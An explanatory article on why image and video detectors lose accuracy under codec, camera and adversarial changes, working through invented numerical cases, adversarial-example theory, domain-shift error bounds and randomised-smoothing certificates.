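# Why Deployed Detectors Fail When Codecs, Cameras or Attackers Change, and Why One-Time Certification Does Not Hold

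## Detectors, thresholds and certificates

A detector is a trained classifier that gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The input may be a video that might be fake, a mammogram that might show a tumour, or a frame from a car's camera that might show a pedestrian crossing. Developers test a detector on inputs with known answers, and a testing body or regulator may certify it based on that test. In service, the detector receives inputs from other cameras and compression software, and from people who may want it to fail. Any difference between the test inputs and the inputs that arrive now is called distribution shift. Distribution shift that arises while the detector is in service, whether by accident or intent, is called drift.

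How much of a test result still holds after drift depends on what changed. Many things can change, because a long chain of hardware and software alters the data before it reaches the detector.

### From the lens to the verdict

When a phone records video, light passes through the lens to the sensor, a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electric charge. Each photodiode sits under a single colour filter, so it records only red, green or blue. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, then turns these readings into a picture within milliseconds. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of phone cameras, sets out the steps for a still photograph, and a video frame goes through much the same ones. The chip subtracts the small reading that the sensor gives in total darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the picture, where less light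 lands. It then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the surrounding pixels, which is called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimates. White balance removes the tint of the lighting, and a tone curve reduces the bit depth of each value from between 10 and 14 bits to between 8 and 10. Noise reduction smooths out grain and can also remove fine texture. Many chips also sharpen the picture, which *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes as boosting its high-frequency components, meaning edges and fine detail.

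Manufacturers do not all do this the same way. Two companies can tune the same chip differently, and one company may sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia than in Europe. Each choice can leave a faint statistical mark, called a forensic trace, in the pixels, often in the fine detail. Software that generates fake video can leave traces too, and some fake-video detectors depend on them.

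Next, a codec compresses the frame for storage. If the owner uploads the clip, the platform often decodes and recompresses it. The machine running the detector then decodes the file into pixels, converts the colours and resizes the frame to the dimensions the neural network expects. These steps also vary. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, found that common decoding libraries produce different pixel values from the same JPEG file. Such mismatches, together with differences in how the hardware runs the network, cut image-classification accuracy by up to 9.97%. Finally, the network computes a score, and software compares it with the threshold.

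### What a lossy codec discards

A codec compresses video and restores it for viewing, but a lossy codec doesn't restore it exactly. Much of the saving comes from predicting frames from one another. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the common H.264 format stores an I-frame on its own, predicts a P-frame from an earlier frame, and predicts a B-frame from an earlier and a later one. To predict a frame, the encoder cuts it into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and finds the best match for each block in the other frame. It stores the offset between the two (a motion vector) and a correction for any remaining difference. The loss comes from quantisation, which is rounding. The encoder rewrites a block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, a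 strength of 47 becomes 5 and is restored as 50, while a strength of 3 becomes 0 and is lost. Fine patterns are mostly weak, so they tend to vanish first. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) notes that JPEG exploits the same fact in still images.

Users of x264, a popular H.264 encoder, usually control the loss through a quality setting called the constant rate factor, or CRF. According to FFmpeg's *H.264 Video Encoding Guide*, the scale runs from 0 to 51 with a default of 23, and adding 6 roughly halves the file size. The amount of rounding can vary within a clip even when the CRF is fixed. In an example from slhck.info's *CRF Guide (Constant Rate Factor in x264, x265 and libvpx)* (2017), the encoder compresses a clip at CRF 18 by raising the quantisation parameter to 20 in fast-moving frames and lowering it to 16 in quiet ones, because people notice less detail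 in things that move. Two clips with identical settings can therefore lose different amounts of detail. Re-encoding, which means decoding a file and compressing it again, usually adds further loss. A viewer may not notice it, but it affects the fine detail where forensic traces often lie.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A higher score means the input looks more like the target, whether the target is a fake or a tumour. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, and moving an input across it changes the verdict. Every threshold produces two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of targets that the detector catches, called sensitivity in medicine and often recall in machine learning. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. An operating point is a chosen threshold together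 with its two rates.

Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also flags more harmless inputs, and the right balance depends on the use. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, compare two medical uses of AI. A system that decides which scans a doctor should read first needs near-perfect sensitivity but can tolerate low specificity. A system used as a second reader in breast screening may have to match a human reader on both. Developers often fix the threshold in advance on validation data, which assumes that those data will remain representative of future patients.

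A third number, the AUC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all possible thresholds.

An invented fake-video detector shows how the numbers fit together. Suppose that the scores of real clips follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, that the scores of fakes follow one with mean 3, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With the threshold at 2.33:

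- the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(2.33), or about 1%
- the true-positive rate is 1 − Φ(2.33 − 3) = Φ(0.67), or about 75%
- the AUC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98, because the difference between a random fake's score and a random real clip's score has mean 3 and standard deviation √2

### Moved scores and lost separation

Now the platform that uses this invented detector changes its codec. There are two quite different ways for that to go wrong.

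In Case A, the new codec raises every score by 0.5, for real and fake clips alike. Scores for real clips now centre on 0.5, and the share above 2.33 grows from 1% to about 3.4%. On a platform that handles a million real clips a day, false alarms rise from about 10,000 to about 34,000. The detector also catches more fakes, now 88%. The AUC stays at 0.98 because adding the same amount to every score does not change their ranking.

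In Case B, the heavier compression removes part of the forensic trace, and the fakes' mean score falls from 3 to 1.5. Real clips score as before, so the false-positive rate stays at 1%, and an operator who monitors only false alarms would not notice the problem. But the true-positive rate drops to Φ(1.5 − 2.33), about 20%, and the AUC drops to Φ(1.5/√2), about 0.86.

The easiest repair is recalibration, which means moving the threshold or rescaling the scores without retraining the detector. This works completely in Case A. The operator runs known real clips through the new codec, finds the score that only 1% of them exceed, and moves the threshold there, to 2.83. In Case B, the operator can restore the 75% detection rate only by lowering the threshold to 0.83, which makes the detector flag 20% of real clips.

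| Invented detector | Threshold | False positives | True positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Case A, old threshold | 2.33 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| Case A, recalibrated | 2.83 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Case B, old threshold | 2.33 | 1% | 20% | 0.86 |
| Case B, threshold lowered | 0.83 | 20% | 75% | 0.86 |

No threshold restores both rates in Case B, because the two bell curves now overlap more and moving the threshold doesn't reduce the overlap. The operator needs a retrained detector, a different one, or less compressed clips. Even in Case A, if half of the uploads still arrive through the old codec, the operator has to know which codec each clip came through and keep two thresholds.

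Real detectors show both patterns, sometimes mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues saw something close to Case A when mammograms came from new scanners. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that resetting thresholds on a new collection of videos restored the false-positive rate but reduced detections, especially where the AUC was low.

### Three kinds of drift

A new codec changes the inputs. Drift can also change how common the targets are, or what counts as a target. To keep these apart, write X for the input, Y for the correct answer, and P for how often each occurs. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, give the standard definitions:

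- **Changed inputs**, or covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same.
- **Changed prevalence**, or label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the look of each class, stays the same.
- **Changed relation between input and label**, or concept shift: P(Y | X) itself changes.

A change in prevalence can ruin a detector's usefulness without changing either error rate. Suppose the invented detector performs as tested on 10,000 clips. If one clip in ten is fake, it catches 750 fakes and flags 90 real clips, so 89% of its alarms are right. If one clip in a thousand is fake, it catches seven or eight fakes and flags about 100 real clips, so only 7% of its alarms are right. Yet its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, rises from 96.6% to 99.0%. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation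 Under Delayed Labels*, recommend monitoring recall and specificity because they stay the same when only prevalence changes, whereas accuracy and precision (the share of alarms that are right) change even though the detector separates the classes as well as before.

The correct label for an input can change even when the input does not. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the example of health centres that apply slightly different grading scales, so that the same scan gets a different label in each. Similarly, a video platform might decide to start counting real footage enlarged by AI as fake. Its detector would give every clip the same score as before, but some of the verdicts would now be wrong. Castro and colleagues see no clean fix for this kind of drift beyond the tedious work of reconciling or redoing labels.

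Codec changes, camera swaps and deliberate perturbations all count as changed inputs, but the textbook formula for covariate shift fits them badly. In Case B, for example, suppose that half of all clips are fake. Before the codec change, a clip that scored 1.5 was equally likely to be real or fake; afterwards, it is fake with a probability of about 75%. The probability of each answer given the score has changed, even though the definition of "fake" has not. This mismatch explains why Abdelsamea and colleagues list scanner differences under both covariate shift and conditional shift, in which P(X | Y) changes.

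Castro and colleagues make this clearer by adding a third quantity, Z, for the physical reality behind the picture, such as the patient's anatomy, and treating the image as an imperfect measurement of it. In acquisition shift, P(X | Z) changes, which means the same anatomy is measured differently. This can happen with a new camera, a new scanner or an update to its image-processing software. A codec has the same effect at a later stage, changing the pixel values while the scene and the correct answer stay fixed. A new video generator is different because it changes the fakes themselves, before any camera or codec is involved.

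An adversarial perturbation also changes the pixels while leaving the content the same to a person, but an attacker chooses the change to make the detector err. Someone who wants fakes to pass has no reason to alter other people's real clips, so the result tends to resemble Case B, with fewer fakes caught and no rise in false alarms.

Several kinds of drift often occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model built on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men and then used with ordinary hospital scanners, where both the machine and the patients differ. Correcting for the wrong cause can make the model worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the usual corrections for changed prevalence assume that nothing else has changed, and may badly degrade a model's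 calibration when the real cause is a change in the images.

Alarms can rise because the codec has changed or because more clips are fake, and counting them does not show which. If a tenth of all clips are fake, Case A raises the invented detector's alarms from 8.4% of clips to 11.8%, but so would a rise in fakes from 10% to about 15% with the old codec still in place. An operator can separate the two explanations with a sentinel set, a group of inputs with known answers sent through the live processing chain. The known real clips score higher than before in Case A, but not when only the share of fakes has changed.

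### Two things called a certificate

A product certificate is a statement by a testing or regulatory body that a detector met stated requirements when tested. For the invented detector, it might record a 1% false-positive rate and a 75% true-positive rate at a threshold of 2.33 on clips from the old codec. These rates are averages over the sample of clips tested. When the new codec arrives and Case B follows, the certificate is still an accurate record of the test, but the deployed detector misses four in five fakes.

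A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a detector's verdict on a single frame will not change as long as the altered frame stays within a stated distance of the original, called the certified radius. The proof covers every change within that radius, including those from attacks not yet invented, which testing on samples cannot do. It does not show that the verdict is correct, so a fake that the detector passes as real can still have a valid certificate. The radius measures differences in pixel values, which have no fixed relation to what a person would notice, so a re-encoding that looks harmless can move a frame outside it.

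## How a small change moves an input across the decision boundary

A frame's certified radius cannot exceed its distance to the nearest frame that gets the opposite verdict. In neural networks that distance is often very short, even when random noise many times larger rarely changes the verdict. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a detector that only multiplies and adds.

### Many small changes add up

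Suppose a detector multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If the pixel values change by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the score changes by w·δ, whatever the image shows. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose also that the weights all have the same size m, some positive and some negative, and that every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε.

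If coin flips decide whether each pixel value goes up or down, most of the effects on the score cancel. The change in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of εm√n. Someone who knows the weights can lower the score by lowering every value that has a positive weight and raising every value that has a negative one. The effects then add up instead of canceling, and the score falls by εmn. That is √n ≈ 388 times the typical random change, although each pixel value moves by the same amount in both cases.

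Suppose the invented fake-video detector, with its threshold of 2.33 and average fake score of 3, is linear. Suppose also that random brightness changes of one level out of 255, too small for anyone to notice, typically move a score by 0.01. If the direction of each change is instead chosen to lower the score, changes of the same size lower it by 3.88. The average fake then drops from 3 to −0.88, below the average real clip.

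Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), when many researchers blamed such failures on the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They argued that networks are too linear, and that close to a given image, a network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient (how fast the score changes with each pixel value) as the weights. By this reasoning, training on random noise also gives little protection, because the noise has no effect on the score on average.

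The factor of 388 depends on the weights being equal in size. If a single pixel carried all the weight, random and chosen signs would move the score equally far. This dependence disappears if we instead fix the total length of the change, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The shortest change that reaches the boundary runs along w, and its length is the gap between score and threshold divided by ‖w‖. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the matching condition that small perturbations can succeed when this gap is much smaller than ‖w‖. A change in a random direction has to be roughly √n times as long as the shortest one to reach the boundary, however the weights are spread.

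An attacker may also control only part of the change to the input, for instance because a codec destroys most of what they add. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analysed an attacker who can use only k randomly chosen directions out of n. The shortest successful change is then about √(n/k) times as long as it would be with all n directions, so losing 99% of them makes it only about ten times as long. In their tests on four image classifiers, the average length was within 10% of the formula even at k = n/100. The directions that survive a codec aren't a random selection, so the formula is only a rough guide for re-encoded video.

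### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The same geometry lets a tester estimate the distance to the boundary from errors in random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with an image that a linear classifier gets right and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. The noise shifts the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. If the image lies at distance d from the boundary, its score is d‖w‖ away from the threshold. An error occurs when the noise shifts the score by more than that in the wrong direction, which has probability

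μ = 1 − Φ(d‖w‖ / σ‖w‖) = Φ(−d/σ).

The weights cancel. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve back into a position on it.

In their example, pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original. That distance does not depend on the number of pixel values, n, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, does. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from the original. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, it is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. With 150,528 values, it would be 38.8 away, about 167 times as far as the nearest error. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of visibly noisy images and still misclassify an image that no viewer could tell from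 the original.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula applies to them. For images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with an attack algorithm that takes repeated steps along the gradient. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The largest departures came from a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training), whose errors lay farther away than the formula predicts.

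For a single image the noise estimate can be well off, so operators cannot rely on it as a safe distance. On one CIFAR-10 image, the formula put the nearest error at 0.081, but the search found one at 0.159. On one ImageNet photograph, the errors in noise that were labeled "miniature poodle" implied that the nearest such error was at 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

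The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that no choice of boundary shape avoids the problem for the noisy copies themselves. Suppose that noisy copies of an image land in an error region of any shape with probability μ, below one half. The probability that a noisy copy lies within distance r of an error is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ). Setting this bound to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to an error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. A flat boundary achieves this maximum.

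The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to the limit, so their designers could do little to increase the distance to the nearest error except reduce the error rate in noise. At σ = 0.6, a median distance of 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. But the theorem applies to noisy copies, and a clean image may lie farther from any error than its noisy copies do.

### Why a codec is neither noise nor an attack

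A codec applies the same rounding rules to every clip, whatever the detector's weights, so its changes are neither an attack nor random noise. Ford and colleagues came across the difference by accident when they tested a network trained on noisy images against a public set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. The network was 57% accurate when they added the heaviest Gaussian noise themselves, in memory. It was 10% accurate on the published versions, which the publishers had saved as JPEG files, although people can hardly tell the two sets apart. Averaged over five noise levels, JPEG compression cut this network's accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3% and an ordinary network's from 40.3% to 36.6%, which removed most of the benefit of training on noise.

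Small changes to an input can move a linear score even if their signs match those of the weights only slightly more than half the time. In the linear version of the invented detector, changing every value by one brightness level raises the score by 3.88 if every change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs match at half of the values, the effects cancel. If they match at 56.4% of the values, the score rises by 3.88 × (0.564 − 0.436), or about 0.5. In Case A, the codec produces this imbalance on every clip.

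Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, measured such shifts on a linear score. A pretrained model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the detector projects that list onto the difference between the model's representations of "an AI-generated image" and "a real image". They saved 80 photographs at 7 sizes with 19 codec settings. The other 132 combinations shifted the average score by 0.91 standard deviations (root mean square) from the reference version. If the scores of real photographs follow a bell curve, an upward shift of that size raises a 1% false-positive rate to about 8%. They subtract the shifts measured on real photographs, but note that real photographs cannot show what scores fakes get after the same processing.

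A codec can also remove the pattern the score depends on. Suppose fakes carry a faint trace that real clips lack, a pattern u with strength a. This trace adds a(w·u) to the score of every fake. If the codec halves a, it also halves the score gap between fakes and real clips, which is how Case B arises. Heavy JPEG compression also introduces visible 8-by-8 blocks (*FAIR*, 2026), so one codec can erase an old pattern and add a new one. A codec may also remove only part of a pattern. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), JPEG compression weakened the excess of very fine detail that marks some generated images, but the excess was still clear at quality 60.

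In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) separate the two effects by subtracting each image's original score from its score after compression. If real and fake images shift the same way, the detector is using compression as evidence for one class. If the two classes move toward each other, compression is probably destroying traces. To demonstrate this, they trained three detectors of the same design on the same photographs and matching fakes, and varied only which images they compressed. Scores ran from 0 (real) to 1 (fake), and the shifts below are averages over a range of JPEG qualities.

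| Training images | Mean shift, real images | Mean shift, fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random qualities | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only fakes compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

The same JPEG compression pushed the second detector's scores toward "real" and the third's toward "fake". A platform therefore can't predict a new codec's effect on a detector's scores from the codec alone.

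Camera changes, such as a new tone curve or white balance, tend to shift large areas of the picture together, so defences against fine-grained changes may not help. Ford and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, where an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for an ordinary one. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) similarly reports that training on noise or attacks made networks more robust to fine-grained changes but less robust to the broadest ones.

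### Useful but fragile features

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why training gives so much weight to patterns that small changes can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that those patterns are real and help the classifier get the right answer.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input. A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a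 classifier will rely on non-robust features whenever they help it predict the label.

Their main experiment isolates these features. They perturbed each training image slightly so that a standard classifier classified it as a chosen target class, then relabelled the image as that class. A perturbed dog might now be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog, and nearly every label would seem wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these images was still 63.3% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

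Some of that accuracy could have come from visible features that the perturbations had slightly strengthened. A harder version of the experiment addresses this by always labeling images of one class as another, so that visible features point to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered images and help classify them. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite constructed examples that don't.

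The two accounts are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about compression. On the linear account alone, a codec does harm to the extent that its changes line up with the weights. If they line up equally for real and fake clips, the result is Case A, which recalibration repairs. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a forensic detector relies on faint, fine patterns because they predict the label. A codec discards those patterns first, so compression should lead to Case B, which recalibration cannot repair. Detectors trained on similar data should also tend to fail together. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues found that the better a network design learned from the relabelled images, the more often attacks made for the original classifier also fooled it.

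A feature is "fragile" here if the worst change within a set limit can reverse it. A codec does not search for that change, so a feature that an attacker can easily reverse may survive ordinary compression, as the excess of fine detail did at JPEG quality 60.

A detector can also tell real images from fakes by their file history if the two classes in the test collection were saved differently. In one collection examined in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), every real image used one table of JPEG rounding steps and every fake used another, so the file header alone separated the classes. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) attributes an apparent improvement in detection under heavy compression to a collection of JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. A platform that re-encodes every upload removes such differences. Developers can avoid relying on them by processing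 both classes identically before training, but training cannot restore a trace that the codec has destroyed.

Researchers have not settled on one explanation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can change many overlapping features slightly and produce a large change in one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that this overlap is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary. The overlap explanation is also compatible with the one based on fragile features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built a toy model with 100 features, 70 of them deliberately faint, and found that adversarial training dropped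 exactly those 70.

### Where the linear picture fails

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks respond along straight lines from an image and found marked non-linearity even within small perturbations, more of it in the direction of an attack than in random directions. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. It does less damage to the noise formula, which needs a nearly flat boundary but not a linear score, since a score can rise unevenly on the way to a flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices through three classifiers and saw little curvature in the decision boundaries, except where the boundaries of several classes met.

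*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. If the classes differ strongly along the weight vector w, the gap between score and threshold is large and a small change won't close it. The risk is greatest for detectors of faint traces, where the gap is small.

Ford and colleagues found a clear exception to the link between noise and attacks. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations but was only 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn grey values into black or white, which cancels small changes to each pixel and makes the network's response highly nonlinear. A network can therefore perform well against one kind of change and poorly against another.

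Re-encoding adds a further difficulty because it moves an image a long way in this geometry. If it alters the 150,528 values by two brightness levels out of 255 (root mean square), the image moves a distance of 2/255 × 388, or about 3. That is 16 times as far as the poodle error at 0.189. The verdict may still stay the same, since much of the movement can run parallel to the boundary, but a sentinel set is a better guide to the score that far away than the gradient at the original image.

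Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation that does not assume a linear score in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated the number of dimensions filled by all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard ImageNet network, the estimate was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, while natural images of one class fill about 20. A region that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure.

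## What a test result or a robustness certificate guarantees

The argument against certifying a detector once, before it enters service, has four premises:

1. A test estimates how often one detector errs on one distribution of inputs.
2. That distribution changes in service.
3. The test result limits the error rate on the new distribution only if something limits the change.
4. Nobody knows the change in advance.

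If all four premises are true, a certificate issued before deployment cannot guarantee an error rate afterwards. Whether the distribution changes is an empirical question that depends on the site. A camera fixed above a factory conveyor may deliver similar images for years, while a video platform cannot control which phones and editing apps people use. The other premises depend mostly on mathematics. A robustness certificate's proof covers every change within the certified radius, including unforeseen ones, so it seems to offer a way around these premises.

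### What 300 trials without an error show

Suppose a tester runs 300 real clips through a detector, and the detector flags none of them. If its false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n trials without an error give a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 error-free trials.

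The calculation requires independent trials. Three hundred frames from one clip are not independent, because anything odd about that clip affects them all. Testing on authentic clips doesn't measure how many fakes the detector misses. Most importantly, the test clips must come from the same mix as the clips the detector will process in use.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags every real clip from one model of phone, which supplies 0.5% of real uploads, and makes no other false alarms. A random test of 300 real clips has a 22% chance of including none from that phone and so finding no errors. The tester's 1% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is then correct, since the true rate is 0.5%. If the phone later supplies 30% of real uploads, the rate rises to 30%, although the detector has not changed. A larger test would probably have revealed the problem with this phone, but it could not have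 covered phones that were not yet on sale.

### How much the error rate can rise

The standard mathematical result on errors after a shift comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). Write S for the old distribution, T for the new one, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a detector h on each. Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is

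ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

- **ε_S(h)** is the error rate on the old inputs, which an ordinary test estimates.
- **½d(S, T)** measures how different the two sets of inputs look to detectors of the same family, for example all networks of one design. Any two detectors in the family disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. This term is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. Estimating it takes no labels, because two detectors can disagree whatever the right answer is.
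- **λ** is the lowest total, error on old inputs plus error on new inputs, that any single detector in the family can achieve. It is small if one detector could handle both.

λ includes an error rate on the new inputs, so measuring it requires correct labels for some of them. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the most relevant case, which is reasonable for their example of a spam filter moved from one user to another. Assuming a small λ is riskier when a codec may have destroyed the evidence that every detector in the family needs.

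The invented fake-video detector shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose half of all clips are fake and the family contains one detector for every possible threshold on the score. In Case B, where the new codec weakens the trace in fakes, the error rate at the old threshold rises from 13% to 40%. The disagreement term is 27% and λ is 32%, so the bound comes to about 73%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of flipping a coin. This calculation of λ also used the fakes' new average score, which the operator wouldn't know.

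An operator cannot work out a detector's error rate from unlabelled scores alone. After the codec change in Case B, scores for real clips are centred on 0 and scores for fakes on 1.5, with half of the clips in each group. The operator would see the same overall scores if the codec had erased the trace from fakes completely and added a similar pattern to real clips. With the threshold still at 2.33, the error rate is 40% in Case B but would be 60% if the codec had done this.

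The sampling term is also a practical problem because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of verdicts the family can produce. Even for a VC dimension of 1,000, which is tiny for a neural network, reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 60 million unlabelled clips from each codec.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) avoids λ by assuming that the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. The average loss, a smooth stand-in for the error rate, can then rise by at most ρL. L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input, and ρ is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to produce the new distribution. According to the paper, without this assumption the bound needs a further term that cannot be identified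 from unlabelled data. Codec changes often violate the assumption, as in Case B, where a score of 1.5 came to mean "probably fake".

Even where the assumption holds, the bound may be too loose to be useful. Re-encoding can easily move a 224 by 224 colour image a distance of 3. If every image moves that far, ρ may have to be 3, and the bound is useless unless L is below one third, because the loss cannot exceed 1. Kumar, Levine and colleagues point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) that the corresponding constant for deep networks is extremely large.

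Someone also has to supply ρ. Estimating it requires samples of the new inputs, which do not exist when a certifier tests a detector before release. Even after release, the estimate is poor when the inputs have many dimensions. By the convergence rate in *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), halving the uncertainty about a distribution with d dimensions takes about 2^d times as many samples. If d were only 20, roughly what Salvatore and colleagues estimated for natural images of one class, that would be about a million times as many.

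Some training methods instead fix ρ in advance and guarantee nothing beyond it. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves a guarantee against attacks up to a chosen size. The chance that the guarantee fails shrinks exponentially as the training sample grows, but the range of changes it covers stays the same.

### Randomised smoothing

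A robustness certificate also sets its limit in advance, but for one input at a time. It has to be a proof because, as Gokavarapu and colleagues stress, a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the state of the art in certification because it works on large networks of any design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave its standard form:

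1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy and count the verdicts. The most common one becomes the verdict of a new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. Use the counts to calculate a lower limit, p_A, on the probability of the most common verdict and an upper limit, p_B, on the probability of any other.
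4. Calculate the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The experiments used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common verdict and 100,000 new ones to estimate its probability. If p_A is not above one half, the procedure issues no certificate.

The proof is easiest with two possible verdicts. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. The certifier knows only p_A about the original classifier, so must allow for the worst classifier with that p_A, which has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the original verdict falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_B = 1 − p_A, this limit is the radius R. It has the same form as the noise formula of Ford and colleagues, but is a proven minimum for the smoothed classifier rather than an estimate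 for the original one.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The radius is then 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or 1.16. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 2 grey levels out of 255, as in the earlier re-encoding example, moves it a distance of 3.04, more than two and a half times the radius. The certificate covers a uniform change of only about three quarters of one level. The verdict may well survive the larger change, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

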